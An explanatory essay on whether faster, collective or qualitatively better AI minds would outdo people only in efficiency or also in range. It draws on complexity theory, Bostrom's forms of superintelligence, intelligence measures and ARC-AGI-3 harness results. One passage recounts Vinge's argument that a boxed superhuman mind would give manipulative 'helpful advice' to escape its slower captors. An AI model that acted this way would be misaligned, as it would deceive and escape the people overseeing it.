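| Steps needed for an input of size *n* | Person | Machine | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | 3.2 billion | 3.2 million billion | 1 million times larger |
| *n*² | 56,000 | 56 million | 1,000 times larger |
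| *n*³ | 1,470 | 147,000 | 100 times larger |
| 2ⁿ | 31 | 51 | 20 units larger |
| *n*! | 12 | 17 | 5 units larger |

If the running time grows as the cube of the input size, the machine can handle inputs 100 times larger, because 100³ is a million. If the running time doubles with each extra unit of input, the machine can handle only about 20 more units, because 2²⁰ is about a million. The gain is even smaller in the last row, where *n*! means 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to *n*, which is the number of orders in which a traveller could visit *n* cities.

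Complexity theorists usually call polynomial methods efficient and exponential ones inefficient. Aaronson admits that this is a rough rule, since a method that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be much faster in practice than one that takes *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. He defends the rule because methods in real use rarely have running times like these.

A better algorithm can help more than a millionfold speed-up. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through *n* cities. Comparing every possible order takes about *n*! steps. A method known since the 1960s records the shortest route through each group of cities and builds longer routes from these records, which takes roughly *n*² × 2ⁿ steps. The person with a pencil could use this method to solve the problem for 22 cities in a century, given enough paper for about 90 million records. The machine, which is a million times as fast, could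 solve it for only 17 cities in that time by trying every order, but for 40 with the better method.

In some cases, people have had the better method. Aaronson describes a logical formula for the claim that 1,001 pigeons fit into 1,000 holes with no sharing. A person sees at once that this is impossible. The standard programs of the time for testing such formulas tried one arrangement after another, and researchers have proved that large classes of these programs need exponential time. The programs could check an arrangement millions of times faster than any person, but this speed gave them no advantage because a person could solve the problem without checking any arrangements.

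A better method is easier to share than greater speed. If an AI finds a better algorithm that people can follow, they can use it too, and the gap between them shrinks to the difference in speed. But people may still be unable to carry out the algorithm before the deadline, and they might never have found it themselves.

### Impossible problems and expensive ones

Some problems also can't be solved with any amount of speed or cleverness. The best-known is the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Turing showed that no program can do this correctly in every case. If such a program existed, somebody could write a second program that uses it to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong. Aaronson describes the proof of the time hierarchy theorem as a scaled-down version of this proof.

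A problem like this is *uncomputable*. It limits AI and, if brains cannot compute more than Turing machines, it limits people in the same way. People and programs can still solve many individual cases, and one may solve more than the other, but neither will ever have a method that works for all of them.

Adding a limit can turn an uncomputable problem into one that a computer can solve, given enough time. For example, running a program for a billion steps shows whether it stops within a billion steps. The logician Kurt Gödel made a similar point about proofs in a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann. No program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether a proof of it exists, but a program can decide whether there is a proof of at most *n* symbols by checking every string of that length. If each symbol is a single bit and *n* is 1,000, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, a number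 with 302 digits. Aaronson points out that the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before any computer finishes checking them.

Gödel also asked whether there was a much faster way to find the proof. If the number of steps grew only like *n* or *n*², he wrote, a machine could replace mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. This is now part of the *P versus NP* question, which is whether a computer that can check a solution to a problem in polynomial time can also find one in polynomial time. Almost all complexity theorists assume that it can't, but nobody has proved it. Many problems that people call intractable, including the travelling salesman problem, are therefore only believed to take too long to solve. An agent that discovered a fast method for one of the hardest of these problems would have a fast method for all of them.

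There is no sign that people have one. Aaronson thinks that if they did, they should be able to factor enormous numbers into primes, which is at least as hard for people as for computers. He isn't even sure that people can efficiently solve all the problems that computers can. They could run the same algorithms with pencil and paper, but he asks why using a pencil should count as a human ability if using a computer doesn't.

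Aaronson's main point is that "possible in principle" covers too much to be useful. His example is a computer that converses exactly as a particular human would by looking up its replies in a table. Two people will never exchange more than, say, 10²⁰ bits, so there are only finitely many conversations they could have. The table could therefore list every possible conversation so far, along with what that human would say next. It would be far too big to fit into the observable universe, but it would be finite, and even a finite automaton could use it. Anyone who says that computers can't converse like humans must therefore mean that they can't do so with a realistic amount of time, memory or program code.

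The same example weakens the claim that people can do whatever AI can. If people are allowed unlimited time and paper, the claim is true only in the sense that a lookup table can hold a conversation. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen imagines an ant that might come to understand human civilisation if it had billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks. No such ant will ever exist, and Branwen adds that the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant.

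Aaronson finds the distinction between polynomial and exponential running time more useful than either a twofold difference in speed or the distinction between finite and infinite. Next year's hardware may erase a twofold advantage. Reading a 400-page book and reading *every possible* 400-page book are both finite tasks, though only the first is feasible. In his view, the gap between polynomial and exponential is a difference in quantity so large that it has to count as a difference in quality too. This undermines the choice between an AI that is only more efficient than people and one that can do things they cannot do at all. With unlimited time, an AI and people could be able to solve the same problems, yet the AI could solve many more of them on every timescale that matters to people.

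### Whether exponential costs would hold AI back

DragonGod draws a different conclusion from the same theory. Many useful kinds of thinking involve search, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of steps a planner looks ahead. If there are 30 options at every step, an AI that can examine a million times as many possibilities sees only about four steps further. DragonGod therefore expects greater speed and memory to be less useful in practice than they sound. If human minds are also already universal, a superintelligence would differ from people only in degree, and that difference would bring little practical advantage.

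The technologist Ramez Naam used similar reasoning against the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself. Computing power per dollar has increased trillions of times since the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard because the computation required rises so steeply with their size. Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its makers could then design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as its makers, which is 70% of the AI's own level. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued that people who work on certain mathematical problems need not fear for their jobs, because those problems will always be hard for computers.

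Branwen breaks this line of argument into premises and disputes most of them. One premise is that intelligent agents mostly face problems that require exponentially more resources as they grow, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals. Others are that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards, and that these small gains never add up to much.

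The first of these assumptions treats the worst case as typical. Exponential running times usually apply to methods that must find the best possible answer to every version of a problem. In the example above, even the cleverer method of this kind for the travelling salesman problem can handle only 40 cities. But researchers have found the exact shortest route through 85,900 "cities" (locations on a computer chip), because problems that arise in practice are often easier than the worst case and researchers have found methods that exploit this. They can handle many more places if a nearly perfect route is good enough. By 2007, they had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest one.

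Protein folding, which Naam cited as a problem that can be exponentially hard, is an awkward example for him because AlphaFold now predicts the shapes of many proteins well without solving the general problem. Myhrvold's examples of success in AI were chess and Go, which are also extremely hard to play perfectly on large boards. Programs beat the best humans at both without playing perfectly, because they only had to make fewer mistakes.

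An agent can also replace a hard problem with an easier one. If a codebreaker tries every possible password made of lower-case letters, a millionfold speed-up lets them search passwords only about four letters longer, so adding five letters is enough to stay safe from the faster search. But Branwen observes that intelligence agencies seldom rely on such searches, and the mathematical difficulty of breaking a code has often been among their least important obstacles. The leaks by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency had intercepted computers in the post to install bugs, tapped cables between data centres and exploited mistakes in software.

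Another reply is that complexity theory deliberately ignores fixed multiples in running time. Careful programming and specialised chips can make the same method thousands of times as fast, and a successful agent can acquire more computers. Branwen also rejects Naam's calculation about self-improvement, since an AI could always match its own intelligence by copying itself. The calculation also holds computing power fixed, but an AI could buy more. However, if each improvement really does need twice as much computing power as the last, no realistic supply of computers will keep up for long.

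Small advantages can have large effects. Magnus Carlsen's highest chess rating was about 2882, and the best program in 2016 had a rating of about 3358. Under the rating formula, the program should score about 94% against him in a single game. Branwen calculates that it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. This treats the expected score as the chance of winning, although the formula counts a draw as half a win. Correcting for draws doesn't change the conclusion, because if some of Carlsen's points came from draws, he would win even fewer games. Similarly, searching four moves further than an opponent may be a modest gain but enough to win nearly every game. Competing to solve a problem first can also make a small advantage decisive, since the second agent to solve it may get nothing.

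Branwen also cites animal brains as an example of diminishing returns. A cat has about 760 million neurons, roughly 11 times as many as a mouse, but it isn't obviously 11 times as clever. Humans have 86 billion, 113 times as many as a cat, and are far more powerful. This shows that diminishing returns need not prevent an enormous difference in power. It is weaker evidence that more computing power would produce such a difference, because elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, and much of the human advantage may come from language and accumulated knowledge.

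The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* claims that complexity theory is of no practical use for judging the limits of AI or people, because its results mostly concern fully general solutions to problems of unlimited size. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Complexity no bar to AI* objects that this goes too far. The theory correctly suggests that sorting a list is easy and that simulating quantum mechanics is hard, and it is even more useful when applied to the average amount of computation needed for an approximate answer. For some problems, mathematicians have proved that even a rough approximation cannot be found in polynomial time unless P equals NP.

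DragonGod's argument is therefore strongest against an AI that applies human methods faster to problems with no shortcuts. The reply about small margins helps much less there. A chess program only needs to be better than its opponent, but a chemist who needs an exact simulation of a large molecule gains nothing from getting slightly closer than a rival if neither finishes in time.

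## Faster minds, larger groups and better minds

An AI that only applied human methods faster would be one kind of superhuman mind. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge distinguished this kind from a stranger one while arguing that people could not safely lock up a superhuman machine and use its advice. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over a few years, he argued, anyone would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. In three years, the masters would do only as much thinking as the prisoner does in about 95 seconds.

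Vinge called a fast mind like this *weakly superhuman*. He used *strong superhumanity* for something that extra speed alone could not give a mind like ours. He found it hard to say what that would be like, so he illustrated the difference with a dog's mind run at high speed: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, those years would pass in less than nine hours, but Vinge evidently doubted that they would produce any such insight. He added that the result might be different if the dog's mind were "cleverly rewired" first, so strong superhumanity depends on how a mind is organised.

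He also thought large computer networks and their users might together become superhumanly intelligent, and he suggested viewing a well-equipped human team as a combined organism.

### Twenty poodles and a program

Four years later, in a mailing-list post called *Genius dogs* (1997), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked a similar question, whether a human brain or a dog's brain would become a superintelligence if it ran fast enough. He thought a human brain could, because a person with enough scrap paper, time and patience can run any program, including a superintelligent one. He guessed that the program might be short enough to memorise, perhaps a description of a neural network and a simple learning rule.

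He described a method that uses dogs. Trainers teach twenty poodles the basic operations of a Turing machine, with coloured lights as the input and a push of the paw as the output. Engineers then copy the dogs' brains into an enormous computer, where the virtual dogs run along a tape and follow the simple instructions beside it. Bored dogs make mistakes, but they don't all get bored at once, so the system takes the majority's answer and gives a simulated electric shock to any dog that disagrees. The program on the tape is either a general learning algorithm or a simulation of a human genius's brain.

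The dogs would have to work very fast. If simulating one second of a human brain takes a million billion steps, and the dogs perform one step per second, they need about 32 million years to produce one second of the genius's thought.

Bostrom's recipe doesn't contradict Vinge's doubt, because Vinge wondered what a fast dog would work out for itself. Bostrom's poodles only carry out a program that somebody else wrote, and a simple circuit could replace them. A speeded-up person who runs a superintelligent program is in the same position, unless that person also found the program.

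### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom's paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms, whose definitions *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes:

- A *speed superintelligence* "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster".
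- A *collective superintelligence* consists of a large number of smaller intellects, and its overall performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system".
- A *quality superintelligence* is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

These definitions use different points of comparison. A fast mind has to beat one human intellect, but a group has to beat every existing cognitive system, including companies and governments. In 2014, an online reading group on LessWrong discussed this chapter of the book in a session titled *Superintelligence 5*. One participant found the difference strange, and another pointed out that humanity is already superintelligent compared with any individual.

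"Qualitatively smarter" is the vaguest phrase in the definitions. According to the group's summary of the chapter, a quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, though it need not be better or faster at the tasks they can do. Bostrom compares this advantage to the difference between humans and other animals, and between people who have a particular mental ability and people who lack it. For example, some people think normally in other respects but cannot recognise or hum a simple tune.

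He suspects that special machinery in the brain accounts for such abilities. Seeing a room in three dimensions takes a massive amount of computation but feels effortless, while a textbook geometry problem feels hard. A mind with comparable machinery for engineering or business strategy would have a big advantage over people, who have to use general reasoning for these things. A member of the reading group gave the example of programming, where people know how to prove that a program is correct, but doing so takes so long that it is usually quicker to fix the mistakes later. Another member admitted to guessing whether a loop should start at zero or one, then running the code to see. A mind that perceived code as people perceive a room would avoid such mistakes without effort. This would only save time on a short program, but it might make it possible to prove the correctness of very long programs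 that would otherwise never be proved correct.

*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) describes quality superintelligence more briefly, as the form that does what humans can't. Leaving out the words "in practice" changes the claim from people running out of time, memory or patience to some tasks being beyond people however long they have, which DragonGod denies. *Human ≠ AGI* also argues that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could achieve all three forms, so it would already be a superintelligence. But we can't tell from a definition how soon a real system would acquire each form.

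Quality may also depend on speed. Bostrom puts human working memory at four or five chunks of information, and suggests that a mind that could hold more might intuitively grasp relationships that people can work out only through "plodding calculation". The reading group's organiser replied that people can already write things down on paper. A participant suggested that human working memory is small because comparing its contents takes a lot of computation. If the brain compares every chunk with every other, the work grows roughly as the square of their number, so going from five chunks to nine about triples it. If the brain tries the chunks in every possible order, the same increase takes it from 120 arrangements to 362,880. An AI that saw a complicated relationship at a glance might therefore be doing thousands of times as much computation as a person does in the same time.

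### Fast minds compared with groups

Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the processors Bostrom compares them with run at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. He infers from the neurons' limit that anything a brain does in under a second can involve at most about a hundred steps in a row. Brains compensate by doing many things at once, as groups do.

More workers speed up only the parts of a job that they can do at the same time. If a tenth of the job has to happen in sequence, one person who works ten times as fast finishes in 10% of the original time. Ten people at normal speed need 19%, and even a million people need slightly more than 10%. People in a group also have to spend time talking to each other. The reading group's organiser concluded that a comparable fast mind can do anything a group can, at least as well.

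One exception the organiser considered is that people in a group know different things and approach problems differently. A single fast mind could try different approaches at different times, but only if it can change its habits of thought. Hall doubted that individual scientists do this well. A fast person would also have to reread notes on subjects that a specialist remembers.

It is unclear how much a group gains from size. Bostrom imagines a planet with enough people to include 700,000 geniuses of the standard of Newton or Einstein, and expects new ideas to appear there at a furious pace. A reading-group participant objected that, by their own unpublished estimate, the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Others thought that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries.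 A researcher on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, recalled that after publishing a simple experiment, they needed a far more complicated one for each new paper. Both explanations fit the decline. A group of AIs could overcome the first problem by organising itself better, but a shortage of easy discoveries would slow any group, however well it worked together.

AI groups could avoid some of the usual problems of human groups. Bostrom describes a "copy clan" of nearly identical programs with a common goal. If a billion copies merged their records every hour, each would know whatever any of them had learned in the previous hour. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that similar AI systems can share both finished knowledge and the raw adjustments that learning makes to them. Such a group begins to resemble one large mind, and faster communication increases the resemblance. Nerve signals travel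 at 120 metres per second at most. If a signal has to cross a brain and return within a hundredth of a second, the brain can't be larger than about 0.11 cubic metres. Bostrom calculates that an electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet and still meet the same time limit.

### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom calls the tasks that a form of superintelligence can do by itself its *direct reach*. Its *indirect reach* also includes whatever it can achieve by first creating other forms. The three forms have different direct reaches because each is especially good at different tasks. But he thinks their indirect reaches are the same, since each form could eventually produce the others. For example, a fast mind could build a better mind to solve a problem that needs one. By the same reasoning, humanity already has this indirect reach if it can ever build any of the three.

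Bostrom's definition requires a speed superintelligence to do everything a human intellect can, so a speeded-up dog is not a counterexample to this claim. But the definition therefore assumes a mind that already has human abilities. In the reading group's next session, *Superintelligence 6*, a participant suggested that an AI with plenty of other resources but a poor quality of mind might work on improving that quality. By the time its quality of mind matched a human's, it would be well ahead overall. A reply raised the possibility of a threshold below which a mind can't use the resources at all. For example, a dog that can't learn to read would not benefit from a thousand years in a library. A population of fast dogs might evolve into something cleverer, but the improvement would come from natural selection rather than from the dogs' own thinking.

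An average person thinking at great speed is a harder case. The person might not need to be good at everything, because one skill could be enough to build others. *Superintelligence 8*, in its summary of a later chapter, gives the example of an AI that is strong at AI research and uses this skill to build its own social skills. The person would still need to have such a skill or be able to learn it. Hall, who suspected that the average person falls just short of universal learning, might have doubted that they could learn it.

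A faster mind would also need stamina. If building a better mind took a million researchers 50 years, one person at a million times normal speed would need 50 years of outside time to do the same work, and would experience them as 50 million years. Vinge expected a weakly superhuman mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. In three weeks, this person would experience about 57,000 years, enough for roughly 0.1% of the work. The person would also need someone in the slower outside world to build computers and run experiments.

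Bostrom's claim is therefore more convincing for a fast society with some excellent researchers than for one fast person of average ability. It also depends on having no deadline, because two minds that could each build the other may take very different amounts of time to do so, and a task due tomorrow leaves no time to build another mind first.

### Whether quality is only extreme speed

A participant in the reading group distinguished faster minds from better ones by how task times change as a system gradually improves. More speed steadily shortens every task, while better quality can suddenly shorten particular tasks and leave others much as they were. This was a reply to the suggestion that a better mind might be just a much faster one, since a person can run any computation slowly.

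The participant's example was a problem about dividing a network, such as splitting a hundred people into two teams so that as many friendships as possible run between the teams. A random split achieves at least half of the best possible number on average, and for a long time researchers knew no fast method with a much better guarantee. In the mid-1990s, Michel Goemans and David Williamson found one that guarantees about 88%, which is enough for anyone who needs a result within 15% of the best. Trying every split at a billion per second would take about 20 trillion years, and a computer 10% faster would still need about 18 trillion. The new method takes a few seconds at most.

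One way to tell a faster mind from a better one is to compare how long two agents take on many different tasks. If one agent is always a thousand times as fast, the difference is speed. If it is twice as fast at some tasks and a trillion times as fast at others, it probably has better methods. A deadline can hide this difference, because even a small gain in speed may let an agent finish a task it would otherwise have failed.

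Another participant gave cases that blur the distinction. Replacing a search that takes *n*² steps with one that takes *n* log *n* steps looks like a gain in speed, but the gain grows with the number of items, from about a hundredfold for a thousand items to 50,000-fold for a million. Searching through possible designs much faster can also look exactly like being a better designer. Repetition can improve the quality of an answer too. A clinical trial with a less efficient design can be as reliable as a cleverer one if it includes more tests.

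Extra speed allows more attempts at a question, but more attempts don't always help. If someone answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and each attempt is independent, the majority answer from 101 attempts is right about 98% of the time. If they are right only 40% of the time, the majority answer is right about 2% of the time. Extra attempts also don't help someone who makes the same mistake every time.

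So quality reduces to speed if a person has the better mind's program and unlimited time to run it. Without the program, the person has to find the method first, and a faster mind may only go through the same unsuccessful ideas sooner. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) likewise separates an explosion in speed from an explosion in intelligence. If everyone in a society thought a thousand times faster, they might notice only that the outside world had slowed down.

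### Which forms have a wider range

Whether an AI does things better than humans or does things humans cannot do at all depends on the deadline and on whether the AI is compared with one person or with humanity. The table compares faster minds, larger groups and better minds with one person of ordinary ability who has pen and paper.

| Form | No deadline | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The same range, with greater efficiency | A wider range, except where the outside world sets the pace |
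| Collective | A wider range if the members can learn or discover things that the person never could; otherwise only greater efficiency | A wider range on work that the members can divide |
| Quality | A wider range if the person could never find or understand its methods; otherwise only greater efficiency | A wider range wherever its methods save enough time |

The first row assumes that the person doesn't die or lose interest before finishing. Without a deadline, a collective of human-level minds has no obvious advantage in range over humanity as a whole, which is already such a collective. Only quality could still give an advantage in range, and whether it does depends on the unresolved dispute over human universality.

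With a deadline, faster minds, larger groups and better minds can all do things that people cannot, but even great speed doesn't help much with some tasks. One reading-group participant observed that a farmer who thinks ten times as fast still gets only one summer a year. Another noted that a superintelligent drug developer might still have to follow patients for years to learn a treatment's long-term effects. A better mind might learn these effects from a shorter trial, whereas a faster mind using the same methods as people would mostly have to wait.

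## Definitions based on performance and cost

Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence describe different ways one mind can surpass another, but they don't measure by how much. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, Eliezer Yudkowsky and François Chollet have proposed measures of intelligence that might. They all judge an agent by the results it gets, rather than by the outcomes it could bring about if it chose to, but they differ greatly in how they account for the resources it uses. To compare them, suppose an AI makes exactly the choices a certain person would make after the same amount of thought, but thinks a thousand times as fast.

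### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, begin with an informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." To make this exact, they describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. An environment can be as small as a game of noughts and crosses or as large as a world, as long as a computer program could generate it and its rewards never add up to more than 1. The intelligence of an agent π is then

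Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every such environment μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. As in Solomonoff's method, each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because they consider a preference for simple explanations part of intelligence.

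Legg and Hutter's measure rewards flexibility. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low because it can only play chess, which is a fairly complex environment and so counts for little in the score. A person would presumably score much higher, though Legg and Hutter admit it is hard to know how well people would do in complex environments. Yet hardly anyone could beat Deep Blue at chess, so a higher score doesn't mean that an agent can do everything a lower-scoring agent can.

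An agent with a wider range can have a lower score than a narrower one. Suppose there are only two environments, a simple one with a weight of 1/8 and a complex one with a weight of 1/1,024. A narrow agent earns a reward of 0.6 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one, so it scores 0.075. A broader agent earns 0.5 in the simple environment and the maximum reward of 1 in the complex one, but it scores only about 0.063. An agent always scores higher than another if it earns at least as much in every environment and more in at least one.

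The weights matter when comparing AI with people because the tasks that people cannot do at all are probably complex. If the shortest program for an environment is 1,000 bits long, perfect success there adds only about 10^-301 to the score. An AI would have to master an enormous number of such environments to raise its score noticeably.

The weights also depend on the *reference machine*, the computer whose programs define K. For example, someone could design a machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces chess and every other program begins with 0. Chess would then have a weight of one half, and Deep Blue would score very well. Legg and Hutter accept that changing the reference machine can change which agent ranks higher. They suggest allowing only simple machines, which would exclude one with chess built in, and they expect the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly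 intelligent agents.

The amount of computation an agent uses has no effect on its score. The environment waits however long the agent takes to reply, and the definition doesn't restrict how the agent chooses its actions. The highest possible score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that extends Solomonoff's ideal prediction method to choosing actions, even though no real computer could run it. Legg and Hutter mention versions of the measure in which an environment's complexity depends partly on how long its program takes to run, but this doesn't include the time the agent spends thinking.

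Under this definition, an AI that thinks like a person but a thousand times as fast is therefore exactly as intelligent as that person. The formula has no time limit, so whoever makes the comparison has to add one for speed to matter. If both then have one second for each reply, the AI can do as much thinking as the person would do in about 17 minutes, so it will usually choose better and score higher.

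### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, proposed in 2008 to measure how improbable an agent's success would be by chance. Rank all the possible outcomes by how much the agent wants them, and find the fraction that are at least as good as the outcome it achieved. Then

optimisation power = −log₂(that fraction)

Optimisation power is measured in bits. If only one random outcome in 1,024 would be as good as the agent's result, that result represents 10 bits, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves 1. A search that uses many resources can also produce an improbable result, so Yudkowsky proposed dividing optimisation power by the resources used. The two measures can rank agents in opposite orders, as they do for two hypothetical agents, Heavy and Light.

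| | Heavy | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation power | 20 bits (about one in a million) | 15 bits (one in 32,768) |
| Energy used | 1,000 joules | 10 joules |
| Bits per joule | 0.02 | 1.5 |

Heavy's result is 32 times as rare, but Light gets 75 times as many bits from each joule. Neither figure shows whether Light could match Heavy if it also had 1,000 joules. Suppose each of Light's runs picks at random from the top 1/32,768 of outcomes. With 1,000 joules, Light could make 100 runs, and the best of them would typically be worth about 22 bits, which is better than Heavy's result. But if all Light's runs reach the same outcome, the extra energy doesn't help, and Heavy can do something that Light cannot.

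Dividing by resources also favours agents that stop early. An agent that tries outcomes at random and keeps the best gets about 10 bits after a thousand tries and 20 bits after a million, so the second 10 bits take about a thousand times as many tries as the first. An agent that gets one bit using a tenth of a joule beats both Heavy and Light on bits per joule, although half of all random outcomes would have been at least as good as the one it got.

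It is also difficult to decide what "by chance" means. Suppose an agent finds a password made of four five-letter words. Finding it is worth about 94 bits if the baseline is 20 random letters, but only 48 if the baseline is four random words from a list of 4,096. On a single task, no baseline can give a worse outcome more bits than a better one, because every outcome at least as good as the better one is also at least as good as the worse one.

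But a different baseline can reverse the ranking by bits per joule. Suppose we compare Heavy and Light with trained engineers instead of random choice. If one engineer in 32 does at least as well as Heavy, Heavy's result is worth 5 bits, or 0.005 bits per joule. If 99% of engineers do at least as well as Light, Light's result is worth only about 0.0145 bits, or 0.00145 bits per joule, so Heavy is now ahead in both bits and bits per joule.

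Some tasks also leave no room for a more powerful agent to do better. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of noughts and crosses, in which a program can explore every possible game. People can play it perfectly, so no AI can do better than a careful person unless it distracts or bribes its opponent.

The fast human-like AI and the person have the same total optimisation power if there is no deadline, since both reach the same results. With a deadline, the AI can search further and may find a rarer result. If we divide optimisation power by the resources used, the comparison depends on which resource we choose. A human brain uses about 20 watts. The AI thinks a thousand times as fast, so if it runs on 20 kilowatts, it uses the same energy as the person on each task. At 200 kilowatts, it would get a thousand times as many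 bits of optimisation per second as the person but only a tenth as many per joule. To combine time and energy in one figure, we have to decide how many joules a second is worth, and a surgeon and a satellite designer would choose different values.

Arbital calls an AI "efficient" relative to human civilisation if people can never predict a mistake that it will make. The term doesn't refer to resource use, so an efficient AI could be slow and expensive. It could still use at least any tactic that a human could think of. A fast human-like AI would not qualify, because it would make the same mistakes as a person.

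### Efficiency at learning new skills

In 2019, the AI researcher Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. If one program needs ten matches to reach a certain standard at an unfamiliar game and another needs ten million, the first is more intelligent under this definition, even if it takes longer over each move, unless it already knew a very similar game. Playing Go superbly after an enormous amount of practice shows great skill, but doesn't by itself show much intelligence.

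*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a test inspired by this idea. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

The test consists of short video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player has a few keys and sometimes a pointer, but no instructions, so it must work out the rules and the goal. Nothing moves until the player acts. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed on their first attempt.

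The score counts actions, and compares them with a human baseline. For each level, the baseline *h* is the median number of actions among people who finished it (the higher of the middle two if an even number did). If the AI needs *a* actions, its score for the level, as *VISTA* (2026) gives it from the official scoring program, is

min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The foundation squares the ratio to penalise trial and error more heavily. (The formula in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text also puts the maximum at 115%.) Each level is weighted by its number, so the second counts twice as much as the first and the third counts three times as much. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so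 it never goes above 100%. The final score is the average across all games.

As with universal intelligence, an agent with a wider range can get a lower score. An AI that completes all five levels of a game but takes twice as many actions as people do scores 25%. An AI that matches the human baseline on the first three levels but can never finish the fourth scores 40%, because the first three levels have 6/15 of the weight. The official test also ends a run if the AI takes more than five times the human median number of actions on a level. An AI that needs six times as many would score about 3% without this rule, but with it the AI scores zero, the same as an AI that could never finish.

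The score counts only actions in the game. The AI can reason for any length of time between moves without penalty, whether that reasoning costs one dollar or a thousand. The prize competition limits computing separately. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists the limit for entries as one graphics processor and nine hours, while tests of leading models on the public games had no such limit.

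The formula also has no term for prior knowledge, which is central to Chollet's definition. Instead, the designers try to give every player the same starting point by making games that rely on basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and purposeful behaviour, and contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They also keep most of the games private. But a company could train a model on thousands of similar games, and the model would then seem to learn quickly because it had already learned much of what it needed. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched the numbers in a puzzle to colours without being told which number stood for which colour.

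### The two scores of GPT-6 Astra

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16% by 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for OpenAI's newest model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference came from the *harness*, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. Astra wrote its notes in shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which meant that the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condensed long conversations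 so that Astra could keep using them.

The 62.7% came from Astra's maximum reasoning effort and the 99.9% from a lower setting called "high". At "high", Astra scored 54.8% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. Keeping earlier work therefore helped more than extra reasoning at each step. The Provider Adapter also cost less and ran faster. On the runs that succeeded in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and took less than a third of the time.

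OpenAI had already noticed the effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up. Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was retained. The Decoder reported Sol's overall score with these settings as 38.3%. Many news reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness, which made the new model's advance look larger than it was.

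Some harnesses add human ideas about how to play. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University, who had seen some of the public games. In another game, it scored 0% with or without that harness. This is less of a concern for the Provider Adapter, because it uses OpenAI's general features for managing long conversations.

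Memory is part of a resource budget, so Astra's two scores show what the same model can do under different budgets. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, since the human players had no notepad but could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier.

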